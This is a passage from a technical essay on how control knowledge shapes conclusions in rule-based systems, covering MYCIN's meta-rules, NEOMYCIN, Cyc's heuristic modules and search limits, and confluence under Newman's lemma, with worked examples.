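The client is 35, has three years' experience, wants a regular income, and is the trustee of a niece's inheritance. Because few people under 40 are trustees, someone has written a meta-rule that rules mentioning trustees are not useful for clients under 40. If the meta-rule's conclusion is marked as certain (1), it deletes rule 2. If it is marked as likely (0.7), it moves rule 2 to the end of the rule order.

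| Run | Rules tried, in order | High risk | Low risk | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exhaustive, no meta-rule | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.7 | 1 | low |
| Stop at the first certain answer | 1, 2 | 0.4 | 1 | low |
| Rule 2 deleted | 1, 3, 4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | **high** |
| Rule 2 moved to the end, all rules tried | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0.7 | 1 | low |
| Rule 2 moved to the end, time for three rules | 1, 3, 4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | **high** |

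Stopping early does not change the conclusion, but it lowers the evidence for high risk from 0.7 to 0.4, which would matter if another rule used that figure. Deleting rule 2 reverses the conclusion, which is the fourth effect of control, even though the four rules and the facts about the client are the same.

The last two rows matter most for Davis's distinction. A meta-rule that only postpones a rule is harmless if the program eventually reaches the end of the list. But Davis designed meta-rules for systems with too many rules to try, where the program may never reach the end. When it doesn't, "probably not useful" has the same effect as "definitely not useful". The meta-rule would still help with most clients under 40, since it frees time for rules that are more likely to apply, but it would disadvantage the unusual client, here the young trustee.

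Some of MYCIN's meta-rules did more than postpone other rules. *Meta-Level Knowledge*, by Davis and Buchanan, presents four of them. The first concerns rules that identify an organism by comparing it with an earlier one. If the culture did not come from a sterile source, the meta-rule concludes that it is "definite (1.0)" that those rules will not be useful. By the criteria in Davis's later paper, the program would delete them. The surrounding text misstates both the condition and the effect, describing the meta-rule as applying to organisms from a *sterile* site and the rules as merely unlikely to succeed.

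The third meta-rule puts rules that do not mention the current goal in their conditions before rules that do. This order keeps Rule 086 until last, so it adds its evidence about an organism's need for oxygen only if the ordinary rules have reached no conclusion. The correct conclusion here depends on the order, although Davis and Buchanan present meta-rules as concerned with utility. Someone who deleted this meta-rule, expecting only to slow the program, could change a diagnosis unless the interpreter enforced the same order elsewhere.

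### How a meta-rule selects rules

A meta-rule could refer to other rules by name, by labels that programmers attach to them, or by their content. Davis chose the last method, which he calls content reference. Meta-rule 1 applies to any rule whose conditions mention a coming recession, and the program finds those rules by examining their code. Each type of condition has a template that records where the condition's subject appears in the code, so the program can find it.

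Davis argues for this method mainly because it makes a system easier to maintain. If meta-rules listed rules by name, then after every edit to a rule someone would have to check every meta-rule that named it, and any others that perhaps now should. If meta-rules used labels, someone would have to keep the labels up to date. With content reference, a programmer adds a new rule "to the pot", and every meta-rule whose description fits it applies to it automatically.

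For the same reason, nothing prompts the person who adds a rule to check whether existing meta-rules apply to it. Suppose a programmer adds this rule to the stock adviser: if the economy is not heading for a recession and the client wants growth, then a certain department store is a likely choice (0.6). The new rule mentions a recession, so meta-rule 1 applies to it. When the index has been rising for months, the program gives the rule a utility of −0.7 and moves it towards the end of the list, although the rule is most likely to succeed when the index is rising. If meta-rule 1 had said "definitely", the program would delete the rule from the list.

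Davis acknowledged that the test for whether a rule mentions something cannot distinguish "the risk level is high" from "the risk level is not high". He reported that this had caused no trouble because the meta-rules written so far were simple, but he expected that finer distinctions would be needed.

A meta-rule can even apply to a rule that never uses the term. Rule 42 recommends the hamburger chain Wendy's for a short-term investment in a small company in the food service industry. It contains nothing about risk. To decide whether it counts as a rule about high risk, the program runs its ordinary rules about risk on the content of Rule 42:

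- Food service depends on foodstuffs, whose prices fluctuate widely, and this is evidence of 0.6 for high risk.
- Food service relies on workers on the minimum wage, which probably (0.6) makes it sensitive to inflation, and sensitivity to inflation is evidence of 0.4 for high risk. Together these give 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.
- If the company's dividends have been steady, there is good evidence (0.8) that they are stable, and stable dividends are evidence of 0.4 against high risk. Together these give 0.32 against.

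Davis does not calculate the total, but MYCIN's original method gives 0.6 + 0.24 × 0.4 − 0.32, or about 0.38. Rule 42 therefore counts as high-risk, and for a client over 60 the program tries it after the low-risk rules.

Suppose an expert decides that fluctuating prices are weaker evidence of risk and lowers the 0.6 to 0.3. The total falls to about 0.15. If MYCIN's usual threshold of 0.2 applies here too, Rule 42 no longer counts as high-risk, so the program no longer puts it after the low-risk rules. The expert has changed when the program considers a hamburger chain by editing an assertion about commodity prices, without changing Rule 42 or any meta-rule.

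Davis suggested that, between consultations, the program could work out which rules each meta-rule covers and store the lists. He proposed this to save time, but a reviewer could also compare the lists before and after each change to the knowledge base.

### The case for writing control as rules

Earlier ways of choosing rules had drawbacks too. In Davis's survey of earlier systems, most of the knowledge about which rule to try next was either in the interpreter, where nobody could change it for just one goal, or in an ordered list with no reasons for the order. A meta-rule states both the advice and the circumstances in which it applies.

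The program can therefore explain some of its control decisions. In a sample consultation, the stock adviser asks about the recent trend of the index of leading economic indicators. When the user types WHY, the program replies that the answer will help it determine a strategy for choosing the share, then prints meta-rule 1. A further command shows that it also used meta-rule 2. MYCIN could cite the rule that needed an answer but could not explain why it tried that rule before another. The example also shows that using meta-rules can mean extra questions for the client, since the program asked this one only to decide how to proceed.

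The strongest argument concerns what Davis calls partial order bugs. Suppose the lender's programmer wants every rule about identity to run before any rule about approval, and the system has only numeric priorities, such as the salience values of CLIPS. The programmer gives the identity rules 6 and the approval rules 5. Later a colleague finds that the identity rules are slow and seldom turn up anything, and lowers them to 4, so the approval rules now run first. The colleague could not tell from the numbers that the order mattered. Davis points out that the same thing can happen during a single run if the program lowers the priority of some rules in response to an event.

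Problems arise when one number represents both how useful a rule is and which rules it must precede. Meta-rules represent these separately. One meta-rule can put identity rules before approval rules, while another rates the identity rules as less useful. If orderings prevail over utility, the identity rules still come first. A programmer can also change the order by editing it in one place.

Meta-rules can form a circle, with A before B, B before C and C before A, and TEIRESIAS did not detect this. Numeric priorities cannot, because numbers always have a consistent order, whatever the programmer intended. Meta-rules therefore prevent an intended order from silently disappearing, but they allow stated orders that cannot all hold. This second error is easier to fix in principle, since a program could search the orderings for circles, whereas no program could recover the reason for choosing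 a priority of 6.

Davis also wanted meta-rules to govern the order of a dialogue. Physicians expect a consultation to cover subjects in a customary order, even where the order makes no difference to the diagnosis. Davis called rules that impose such an order "spectator satisfaction" rules. They change only the sequence of questions, the second of the four effects.

### How little MYCIN needed them

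There is little evidence that meta-rules solve the problem they were meant for, which is choosing among rules when a system has too many to try. Davis reports that he and his colleagues fully specified only about a dozen. MYCIN was still small enough to try every relevant rule, so the mechanism had, in his words, "the character of a solution looking for a problem". He had no experience with a system so large that the advice was crucial, and he argued only indirectly that meta-rules would help there. Large stores of specialised knowledge had made programs better at medicine and chemistry, so he reasoned that knowledge about control might make them better at choosing rules.

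Meta-rules also cannot easily direct a line of reasoning that runs over several goals, because they act on the list of rules for the current goal. They can delete and reorder rules, but they can't limit how long the program pursues one. As Davis acknowledges, they don't affect the order of the conditions inside a rule either, so the purpose of the age condition in Rule 535 remained hidden.

Davis orders the meta-rules with another level of meta-rules, but the levels have to end somewhere, and at the top the interpreter takes the rules in whatever order it finds them. This does little harm in his design, because the program runs all the top-level meta-rules before it acts on any of them and combines their certainty factors in a way that gives the same total in any order. The order at the top would mostly affect which questions the program asks the user first. A design that acted on each meta-rule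 as soon as it succeeded would lack this protection.

### Clancey's objection and NEOMYCIN

Clancey's attempt to teach from MYCIN's rules had exposed their hidden ordering, and he thought MYCIN's meta-rules had the same problem. His example is the second of the four meta-rules that Davis and Buchanan print. If the infection is a pelvic abscess, there is suggestive evidence (0.4) that rules mentioning Enterobacteriaceae (a family of bacteria common in the gut) should be used before rules mentioning gram-positive rods, another group of bacteria.

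The meta-rule gives an order but does not give the reason for it. According to Clancey, the reason combines a general principle, to consider the common causes of a disorder first, with the medical fact that Enterobacteriaceae cause pelvic infections more often than gram-positive rods do. A different infection has different common causes and would need its own meta-rule, so many meta-rules would apply the principle without stating it. A student could watch the program follow the principle in many cases without ever reading it.

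Davis could fairly reply that his meta-rule at least makes explicit what the order is and when it applies, which MYCIN's rule numbers did not. Clancey agreed that meta-rules provided a mechanism for controlling rules, but he thought they lacked a language for stating the strategy itself without reference to particular diseases.

He tried to supply one in NEOMYCIN, a reorganised version of MYCIN's knowledge. Clancey and Letsinger's *NEOMYCIN* describes a system that keeps medical facts separate from strategy. The facts include rules that connect symptoms with causes and a hierarchy of diseases, from infection through meningitis to particular organisms. The strategy consists of meta-rules that never name a disease. One is roughly that if two hypotheses under consideration differ in some feature of the disease process, the program should ask a question that distinguishes them. Another, listed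 after the meta-rule for common causes, directs the program to pursue any unusual causes of a hypothesis. For bacterial meningitis, the hierarchy lists gram-negative rods, Enterobacteriaceae and listeria as unusual causes, and the program takes them up in turn.

In a sample case, NEOMYCIN is considering cryptococcus, a fungal meningitis, and needs to find out whether the patient has leukaemia. It first asks whether the patient is a compromised host, because a "no" would rule out leukaemia and several other conditions at once. The answer is yes, so it asks whether the patient is immunosuppressed. The user replies that the patient has leukaemia, which gives evidence of 0.3 for cryptococcus. In MYCIN the same logic was contained in chains of rules whose conclusions were certain, which the interpreter tried first. NEOMYCIN expresses it in separate screening rules, which a meta-rule tells the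 program to apply.

The reply answers Clancey's objection, since a reader can now find both the principle and the medical fact. It explains less about how the meta-rules are ordered. NEOMYCIN groups its meta-rules into tasks, such as refining the list of hypotheses. For each task the engine tries the meta-rules in their listed order, acts on one that succeeds, and returns to the top of the list. The order therefore determines which question comes next. Clancey admits that some of it is arbitrary. Some meta-rules choose questions by their relation to a hypothesis, for example whether a question concerns a step that makes the disease possible or its most likely symptom. These are in no principled order because he and his colleagues had no theory of which relation should come first. Elsewhere the order reflects a strategy, such as considering alternatives at the same level of the hierarchy before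 more specific diseases, but that strategy is not written in any meta-rule.

In their published demonstration, Clancey and Letsinger ran a simple case on a stripped-down version of NEOMYCIN, with generally only one or two rules to establish each hypothesis, and showed only the stage at which it collects circumstantial evidence. They derived the strategy from records of experts working through cases, and contrast its questions with MYCIN's, which seemed to skip at random among hypotheses. The case shows that the design runs and asks questions in an order a physician could follow, but not whether NEOMYCIN diagnoses as accurately as MYCIN or whether students learn more from it.

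NEOMYCIN gave up exhaustive search, which raises a question about its accuracy. When the user reports circumstantial evidence, the program tries only the rules that connect it with hypotheses already on its current list, or with more specific forms of them. A rule may link alcoholism with a bacterium that causes meningitis, but the program does not apply it unless meningitis or a broader category is already on the list. A physician can learn from the rule what NEOMYCIN treats alcoholism as evidence for, but to know whether that evidence will count for a given patient, the physician also has to know which hypotheses were on the list when the user reported the drinking.

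## Heuristic modules and search limits in Cyc

MYCIN was small enough to try every relevant rule, but Cyc is far too big for that. Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984 to give computers the everyday knowledge that people rarely put into words, such as that two objects cannot occupy the same space at the same time. By 2016 it had 21.7 million assertions, including 99,238 rules that join two relations to give a third, as the grandparent rule does (Sharma, Witbrock and Goolsbey, 2016, *Controlling Search in Very large Commonsense Knowledge Bases*).

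For any one question, Cyc's inference engine can use only a tiny part of this knowledge base. It has to choose that part before it can tell whether the answer is there, and it often stops before it has tried everything. The third effect of control, missing a conclusion that follows, is therefore common in Cyc.

### The epistemological level and the heuristic level

Cyc's knowledge takes two forms. *Epistemological level*, a glossary entry by Cyc's developer, Cycorp, defines the first as the way Cyc expresses knowledge to users and external programs. Cycorp's *Heuristic level* defines the second as the way Cyc stores it.

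People write at the epistemological level in CycL, a language that extends ordinary predicate logic. Cycorp's *Technology Overview* gives the example `(genls Dog PartiallyTangible)`, which means that every dog has mass, occupies space and so on. The relation `genls` links a kind of thing to a broader kind. At the heuristic level, the same knowledge is a path of about a dozen links through a graph, from Dog through Canine, Mammal and Animal to PartiallyTangible.

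Cyc has two levels because it needs to be both expressive and efficient, two demands that McCarthy and Hayes had distinguished. Yuret points out that one language doesn't have to meet both. Cyc at first used two languages, both visible to its users. In the version that Lenat and R. V. Guha described in their 1990 book, a frame language, which describes each thing by a list of its properties, provided the speed, and predicate calculus expressed whatever the frames could not. Yuret attributes this split to the designers' failure to appreciate the distinction between expressiveness and efficiency from the start. As Cyc matured, they gave users a single language and moved the fast formats beneath it, and the system translated automatically between the two levels.

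A person who adds an assertion therefore does not need to know which data structure will store it. But according to Cycorp's glossary, the choice between the levels is sometimes a choice between solving a problem "by programming" and by "OEing" (ontological engineering, the company's term for writing assertions). This suggests that its staff can put a solution in either level, and someone reading the assertions would not see a solution written in code.

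### Modules for common kinds of question

A heuristic module is inference code for one kind of question. The subsumption modules, for example, answer questions about which categories include which others.

A general theorem prover could derive that dogs are partially tangible even if nobody had asserted it directly. Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues list the assertions it would need in *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc*. One is that `genls` is transitive, and another is that if one kind falls under a second, every member of the first is a member of the second. To get from Dog to PartiallyTangible, the prover has to find a kind between them, then another between Dog and that one, and so on. Many candidates don't lead to a proof, since a dog is also a pet, a predator and a possible gift.

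The subsumption module follows the links upward from Dog instead. If Cyc works out in advance which kinds fall under which and stores the results, the module needs only one lookup. Sharma and colleagues mention that a query for every kind of person has more than 6,700 answers, so the time saved can be large. The module gives the same answers as the prover, only faster, as long as the code updates the stored results whenever someone adds or removes a link.

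Most modules of this sort are removal modules (Cycorp, 2021), which settle a goal directly by proving it or by finding values for its variables. The engine can instead perform a transformation, applying an if-then rule to the goal to get a new goal, as Prolog does. Cyc's designers also provided compact ways to state common rules so that removal modules can handle them. One of these is `genls`, which can state that every dog is a mammal without an if-then rule. The engine can therefore handle two assertions with the same English meaning differently, one by removal and the other by transformation.

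The number of modules has grown greatly. Yuret wrote of dozens of specialised inference engines in 1997. *The Cyc® System* (Siegel, Goolsbey and colleagues, 2004) reports hundreds of heuristic modules, and *Guiding Inference with Policy Search Reinforcement Learning* (Taylor, Matuszek and colleagues, 2007) reports about a thousand. Cycorp's overview, written some 35 years into the project, gives over 1,100. These counts may not be directly comparable, because the sources variously count engines, modules and representations. Still, most of the growth seems to have come before 2007, while the knowledge base grew from 2.5 million assertions in 2004 to more than 25 million. New assertions presumably often fit a pattern that an existing module already covers.

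The modules Yuret describes depended only on the form of the assertions, such as inheritance or pairs of inverse relations. Cycorp's later examples include a module that balances chemical equations, and Taylor and colleagues mention modules that serve only a single relation.

### How the engine picks its next step

Cycorp compares the modules to a team. When a question comes in, every module that could help raises its hand, one or two get to work on it for a while, and they pass on subproblems in the same way. Taylor and colleagues describe the machinery behind the metaphor, which they call the inference harness. It has three main parts:

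- The Strategist keeps track of time and memory and interrupts the search if it exceeds a limit.
- The Tactician decides what to do next.
- The Worker does it.

The Tactician chooses among tactics, which are single units of work, such as looking up a fact or splitting a question with two conditions into two questions. For ordinary backward chaining, Cyc uses the Balanced Tactician, which scores each tactic on its type, how many answers it will probably produce, and whether it will probably find every answer. It usually gives better scores to tactics with few expected answers, just as a search for Ann's grandchildren goes faster if it starts with her two children. It also has what Cyc's programmers call Magic Wand tactics, which almost always fail but take so little time that they are worth trying.

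When the engine chains if-then rules, it has a growing collection of unfinished goals and has to decide which to expand next. In the method Sharma and colleagues describe, several functions each give a goal a score. The engine multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results and expands the goal with the highest total. Sharma and colleagues call these scoring functions heuristic modules too, although they don't prove anything. Unlike in Prolog, where a programmer can see the order of work in the program text, the order in Cyc depends on the weights, the scores and which other goals are waiting.

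The system that Siegel and colleagues described in 2004 still included a general theorem prover, although Cycorp's overview presents the heuristic modules as a replacement for one, because a general prover is "hopelessly slow" on so much knowledge. The 2016 engine still used if-then rules through transformations.

Cyc also has rules about how to search, which resemble Davis's meta-rules. Cycorp estimates that Cyc spends 90% of its time using modules, 9% running meta-level rules that consider a change of tactic, such as trying to disprove something instead of proving it, and 1% on rules that consider a change of overall strategy. Cycorp doesn't explain how it measured these shares. According to Taylor and colleagues, manually coded heuristics, not just rules, define how the harness behaves, including when it prunes whole branches of the search because they look unproductive. Cyc can therefore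 miss a proof if the only one is in a pruned branch.

### Limits on time, answers and rule chains

Siegel and colleagues report that users can change dozens of settings that control inference. Cyc stores many queries for reuse, and each can have its own settings, so Cyc can process the same question differently depending on who saved it.

Taylor and colleagues gave each query 150 seconds, and Sharma and colleagues gave each five minutes. The engine had initially failed to answer some of Sharma and colleagues' test queries even after 20 minutes. Cyc keeps its intermediate results, so a user can allow more time without starting the query again.

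Users often need only one answer to a query. Cyc has one solver that produces the first few answers quickly and another that produces them more slowly but finishes the whole list slightly sooner. The better choice depends on whether the user will stop at the first answer, which can't be determined from the assertions.

A user setting controls whether the engine may use transformations, which apply if-then rules to the question. Without them, it can still look up facts and run removal modules. Transformations let Cyc answer harder questions but make the search much larger. Sharma and colleagues found that the probability of success fell rapidly with depth.

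According to Siegel and colleagues, Cyc's engine can also chain forward, applying a rule when someone adds a fact and storing the conclusion explicitly in the knowledge base. A forward rule takes time when the knowledge base changes but almost none when a user asks a question. Queries can therefore use its conclusions even when their search limits would have prevented the engine from deriving them.

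Taylor and colleagues conclude that inference in Cyc "is sound but is not always complete". Cycorp's overview says it is not sound either, because nearly all the assertions in Cyc are true only by default.

### Arguments for and against

Cyc marks each assertion either as monotonically true, meaning true without exception, or as a default, meaning generally true but with exceptions. "Dogs have four legs" and "birds fly" are defaults. An exception may be a whole kind, such as penguins, or an individual, such as a dog with three legs.

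Because defaults can conflict, Cyc collects all the arguments it can for and against a statement instead of stopping at the first proof. It discards those that contradict themselves and compares the rest to decide which to prefer. Cycorp calls this process argumentation. If there are strong arguments on both sides and no way to rank them, Cyc accepts neither the statement nor its negation. In the same position, OPS5 would fire one of the conflicting rules anyway, and MYCIN would combine the certainty factors for and against the statement.

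The result depends on how Cyc ranks arguments, so it matters whether a reader can find the ranking criteria among the assertions. CycL can express such criteria. Cycorp gives "Rule x was entered earlier than rule y, but by a novice" as an example of a statement it can represent, and "prefer an expert's rule to a novice's" could be an assertion like any other. Cycorp's overview also describes Cyc as reasoning about its own arguments when it compares them. But its account of argumentation does not list the criteria or separate those written as assertions from those in code, so a reader can't tell from it which of two conflicting defaults will prevail.

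Contexts also affect what Cyc concludes. Cyc files every assertion in a microtheory, a set of assertions that share background assumptions and must be consistent with one another but can contradict those in other microtheories. Two experts who disagree can each have their own microtheory, and Cyc can report what each would advise. For a given query, the engine uses only the microtheories that count as relevant. Cycorp presents this as a way to save time, but it also determines which arguments can appear. According to the overview, when inference reaches distant contexts and meets a contradiction, the engine stops searching in that direction. A line of reasoning can therefore end because of an assertion that has little to do with the question.

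The disagreement about soundness is partly over what the word means. Each step Cyc takes may be valid given the assertions it uses, but with defaults, a conclusion can follow from some of the assertions and fail once the others are considered. Stopping a search early can therefore make Cyc return an answer that a longer search would overturn, whereas in pure Prolog it can only miss answers.

### One question under three limits

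An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose the knowledge base has two facts, that Pip is a bird and that Pip hatched in the Cape colony, and three if-then rules:

1. Birds fly. (Default.)
2. Penguins do not fly. (No exceptions.)
3. Every bird that hatched in the Cape colony is a penguin. (No exceptions.)

A user asks whether Pip flies. Assume that the engine looks for arguments on both sides under the same limit on the number of rules it may chain together, and that an argument without exceptions defeats a default.

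| Rules allowed in a chain | Argument for | Argument against | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | none | none | no answer |
| one | rule 1 | none | Pip flies |
| two | rule 1 | rules 2 and 3 | Pip does not fly |

With no rules allowed, the engine can only look for a stored fact about whether Pip flies, and there is none (the third effect). With one rule, it concludes that Pip flies because birds fly. It also tries rule 2, which turns the question into whether Pip is a penguin, but it has no rule left to establish that. With two rules, it can use rule 3 to establish that Pip is a penguin, and the answer reverses (the fourth effect). All three rows have the same assertions, and a person who read them would give only the last answer.

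Cycorp recommends that applications show users the arguments on both sides as well as the verdict. This is a safeguard when the engine has found arguments on both sides. In the second row it has found only one side, so the user would see an argument that Pip flies and nothing against it.

Writing the exception into rule 1, as Cycorp does when it records that birds fly except for penguins and cassowaries, does not help because the engine must still determine whether Pip is a penguin. If it cannot prove this within the limit and treats that failure as a "no", it does not apply the exception.

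Running rule 3 forward does help, because Cyc would derive that Pip is a penguin and store it when someone records where Pip hatched. Rule 2 alone then gives an argument against flying, so Cyc reaches the right answer within the one-rule limit. Another remedy is to define a kind called Cape colony birds, make Pip a member, and link the kind to penguins with `genls`. A subsumption module can then show that Pip is a penguin without using up a rule, although the knowledge base reads almost the same in English as it did before.

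A time limit can have the same consequences, but less predictably, because the point where the search stops also depends on the computer's speed and the order in which the engine processes its goals.

### Learning which tactic to try

Cyc's programmers had tuned the Balanced Tactician's scores by hand for years. Taylor and colleagues tested whether a program could learn to do better. They used ResearchCyc, a version of Cyc for researchers, and reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a reward.

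Their learner consisted of five small neural networks, one for each type of tactic it handled. Each network took the features of a tactic, such as its expected number of answers, and returned a score. Taylor and colleagues started with 100 sets of networks with random weights, ran each set on 382 training queries, and bred the next generation from the sets that did best. A set did better if it used fewer tactics to find a first answer, but each query it missed that the Balanced Tactician could answer counted against it as much as 10,000 tactics. Without that penalty, a set could have done well by giving up quickly.

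On 381 queries that the learner had not trained on, the best networks after 14 generations used fewer tactics than the Balanced Tactician in each of three trials. As an external program, the learner took slightly more computing time than the built-in tactician, 1,356 seconds against 1,271 for the whole test set. Taylor and colleagues then built it into the engine. Its median time to a first answer was about half as long, but its mean time was about 30% longer because it did worse on a few very long queries.

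Cyc answered nearly the same queries with either tactician. Of 1,648 queries, it answered 13 only with the Balanced Tactician and 9 only with the learned one, so the choice of tactician determined whether it had an answer for 22 queries, or 1.3%.

That share is small, but the choice of test queries made a low figure likely. Taylor and colleagues excluded every query that required transformations, because searches with if-then rules are much larger and they wanted to start with an easier problem. Order should have the most effect on what the engine finds in the queries they excluded.

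### Ordering goals when the engine chains rules

Sharma and colleagues tested those harder queries nine years later. They observed that the engine wastes much of its time on rules that are true but irrelevant to the query. For a query about what kinds of event are part of a birthday party, it might try a rule about chemical excitation and the absorption of photons, because that rule also concludes that one kind of event occurs within another, and its conditions are too general to exclude parties.

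In the published version of their paper, Sharma and colleagues give another rule, that if a thing is in a place, and that place is a subdivision of a larger one, the thing is in the larger place too. The rule helps the engine conclude that Angel Stadium is in California from the fact that it is in Anaheim. But if the question is what a certain leaf cell contains, the same rule makes the engine search uselessly for political subdivisions of the cell.

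Their first remedy was to learn where each rule tends to work. They ran a rule's conditions for a fixed time, collected the cases in which it succeeded, and built a decision tree describing them. They built 18,383 such trees. In the tree for the rule about places, built from 1,900 cases, the larger place should be a geographical region. A leaf cell is not a geographical region, so the engine tries that path late.

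The second remedy was a formula that predicts how many answers a goal will produce. It is a linear regression fitted to 2.5 million examples, which came from running a large number of Cyc's stored queries and sampling 40% of the goals that came up. Each example recorded 45 properties of a goal, such as its depth and the number of rules that could apply to it. Some properties mattered a great deal. For example, goals with a single condition succeeded 94% of the time, compared with less than 1% for goals with two conditions.

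They tested both remedies on 3,748 queries that knowledge engineers and programmers had written for real projects, with a limit of five minutes per query. The baseline was the same engine with the weights of the two new scores set to zero.

| Test set | Queries | Answered, baseline | Answered, both scores | Hours, baseline | Hours, both scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military | 307 | 48% | 99% | 13.7 | 0.8 |
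| Biology | 1,705 | 64% | 96% | 55.0 | 4.0 |
| Other, including common sense | 1,736 | 26% | 92% | 100.8 | 6.8 |

Each remedy also helped on its own. In the last set, the decision trees raised the share of answered queries to 81%, and the regression raised it to 86%.

Sharma and colleagues mainly emphasize the speedup, which averaged a factor of 14, but the increase in answered queries is more striking. Based on the percentages in the table, the baseline answered about 1,690 of the 3,748 queries and the improved engine answered about 3,540, a gain of about 1,850 without adding any assertions to the knowledge base.

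The gains in speed and in queries answered largely overlap, because the engine became faster mostly by timing out on fewer queries. In the military set, about 160 queries went unanswered at baseline, and if each ran for the full five minutes, they would account for 13.3 of the 13.7 hours. In the last set, some queries must have failed before the limit, since 1,285 failures at five minutes each would take 107 hours. With a longer limit, the baseline would presumably have answered more queries, and the time saved would have been different.

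The experiment has two limitations as a guide to what Cyc will conclude. Sharma and colleagues count answered queries but do not report whether the answers were correct, which matters because a longer search in Cyc can overturn a default. Their method also favours what has worked before, so a rule that is true of leaf cells but has so far succeeded only with cities will be tried late. They stress that all the assertions stay available, unlike in methods that select a subset in advance. But under a five-minute limit, the engine may never reach a path it has put off, as with the rules that Davis's meta-rules postponed.

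### Vaughan Pratt's questions

Before these experiments, outsiders mostly explained Cyc's failures by gaps in its knowledge. The best-known case is from 1994, when Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, visited and tested the system with his own questions. A mailing-list post, *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, gives a second-hand account of what he found. Cyc had the assertion that bread is food, but not that bread is not a drink, or that food and drink are normally different things. It had the relative sizes of the planets but not their actual sizes. It could establish that lack of food causes hunger and that people can die of starvation, but had nothing connecting hunger with starvation. The post concludes that everything seemed to depend on whether someone had entered the particular fact.

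That must be right for some of these questions, since no amount of searching will produce the diameter of Mars from a list of which planets are bigger than which. For others, an outsider can't easily tell. In *Evaluating CYC*, Ernest Davis (a computer scientist at New York University, not the Randall Davis of the meta-rules) distinguishes the possible causes of failure (2016). The knowledge needed for an inference may be absent, or it may be present and the engine may still fail because its techniques are too weak, the computation takes too long, or it ends up preferring an invalid answer.

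A user can't tell a missing assertion from an unfinished search, since both produce no answer. The 2016 results show that unfinished searches can be common. In the last test set, the baseline failed on 74% of the queries and better ordering cut that to 8%, so at least 66 of the 74 points came from the search rather than from gaps in the knowledge base. Cycorp's staff wrote these queries, often to test what the system could answer, so the knowledge base probably covered them better than it would a visitor's questions. The figures therefore don't show that Pratt's questions failed because of unfinished searches.

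### Do the modules only save time?

Cycorp (2021) defines heuristic modules as specialised code "designed to make inference more efficient". Its overview describes Cyc's epistemological and heuristic levels as logically redundant, since every statement at the epistemological level has a logically equivalent translation at the heuristic level. If that is right, the assertions determine everything that Cyc could conclude, and the modules affect only how quickly it reaches those conclusions.

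The argument is strong for the subsumption modules, because the rule they stand in for is in the knowledge base, where anyone can read it, and a tester could check a module's answers against a slow general prover's on small cases. The argument is weaker in three other respects.

Search limits are one reason that heuristic modules can affect Cyc's conclusions. Under a fixed limit, a faster method finds answers that a slower one misses, so adding or removing a module can determine whether Cyc finds an answer and, when defaults are involved, which answer it finds. Cycorp's claim is about what Cyc would conclude with unlimited time, which users never have.

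Siegel and colleagues describe modules that query databases and web sites and combine the results with Cyc's own assertions. Cycorp recommends this for data that change quickly, such as share prices. The knowledge base then stores what a database column means but not the price itself, so a conclusion that depends on the price can change from one day to the next while the knowledge base stays the same.

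The third difficulty is that equivalence depends on programmers writing each module correctly. A module that balances chemical equations gives the answers that the assertions about chemistry entail only if its code is correct and the assertions are complete enough to entail those answers. With over 1,100 modules, it would be surprising if every one matched exactly.

Outsiders cannot check how Cyc's heuristic modules work, because Cycorp does not publish their code or a full list of them, and part of the glossary entry that defines them is open only to Cycorp employees. Ernest Davis reports that newcomers find Cyc hard to use and its internals even harder to inspect, so any evaluation would depend on the company's cooperation. He called for Cycorp to publish an account of what the inference engine can do, with worked examples that also show why it does not get sidetracked by the wrong rules.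 In 2016 the most recent public version of the knowledge base was OpenCyc 4.0, from 2012, with about two million facts that mostly classify things. Researchers could license a version with five million.

Cyc's explanations do not fully make up for this. Cycorp advertises that Cyc can always give a step-by-step account of its reasoning. But the glossary also describes "HL supports", each of which can stand for thousands or even millions of justifications that are impractical or impossible to write out. When an explanation relies on one, the user sees that a module reached a conclusion but not the assertions that would establish it.

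## Rule sets whose results do not depend on order

For some rule sets, a programmer can prove that the order of work does not change the result, and some languages allow only programs of this kind. Kowalski's formula holds for these programs because control affects only how fast they run and perhaps the order in which answers appear. In return, the programmer usually gives up some ability, such as deleting a fact or sending a payment. By contrast, OPS5 can reverse a recommendation because a clerk re-entered a fact, and Cyc can reverse an answer because a user let it use one more rule.

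### Termination, confluence and Newman's lemma

A run of a rule-based system is a series of rule firings, each of which takes the system from one state to the next. A state consists of the contents of working memory and a record of which matches have already fired. A state is final if no rule can fire in it.

A system terminates if no run goes on forever. It is confluent if any two runs from the same state can be brought to a common state by further firings. A confluent system cannot reach two different final states from the same start, because no rule can fire in a final state to bring the two together. If the system also terminates, every order of firing from a given start ends in the same final state.

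Checking confluence directly would mean comparing runs of every length. Local confluence is easier to check because it concerns only single steps. It holds if, whenever two different firings are possible, the two resulting states can still reach a common state. Newman's lemma, which Max Newman proved in 1942, states that a terminating system is confluent if it is locally confluent.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose two runs from a state S end in different final states, F and G, and their first steps lead to A and B. By local confluence, A and B can both reach some state C, and from C the system runs on to a final state H. H cannot equal both F and G. If it differs from F, then A leads to two different final states, and if it differs from G, then B does. Either way, a state one step after S also leads to two different final states. Repeating the argument gives a run that never ends,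 which contradicts termination.

The lemma fails without termination. Suppose a clerk can approve an application or pass it to the manager, and the manager can refuse it or pass it back. If one run approves the application while another passes it to the manager, the second run can still reach approval, because the manager can pass it back and the clerk can then approve it. Likewise, if one run refuses the application while another passes it back to the clerk, the second run can still reach refusal. The system is therefore locally confluent, but one application can end up approved and an identical one refused.

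### The loan rules

Rule 1 of the loan example approves a complete application with no flag, and rule 2 flags an application from an unlisted country. The two firing orders look like this:

```
                complete, unlisted country
                 /                     \
          rule 1 fires             rule 2 fires
               /                         \
          approved                     flagged
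              |                     (no rule can fire)
         rule 2 fires
              |
      approved and flagged
      (no rule can fire)
```

Both branches stop, and they stop in different states, so the rules are not even locally confluent.

The fix is to settle all flags before any approval. A programmer could do this in OPS5 with goal elements, and in CLIPS by giving every flagging rule a higher salience than every approving rule. Only the right-hand branch is then possible. If the lender has several flagging rules, they can still fire in any order among themselves. But each only adds a flag, and none tests whether another flag is absent, so two runs that start with different flagging rules reach the same state once both rules have fired. The flagging stage is therefore locally confluent. It also terminates, so by Newman's lemma it has one final state, and the approvals start from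 there.

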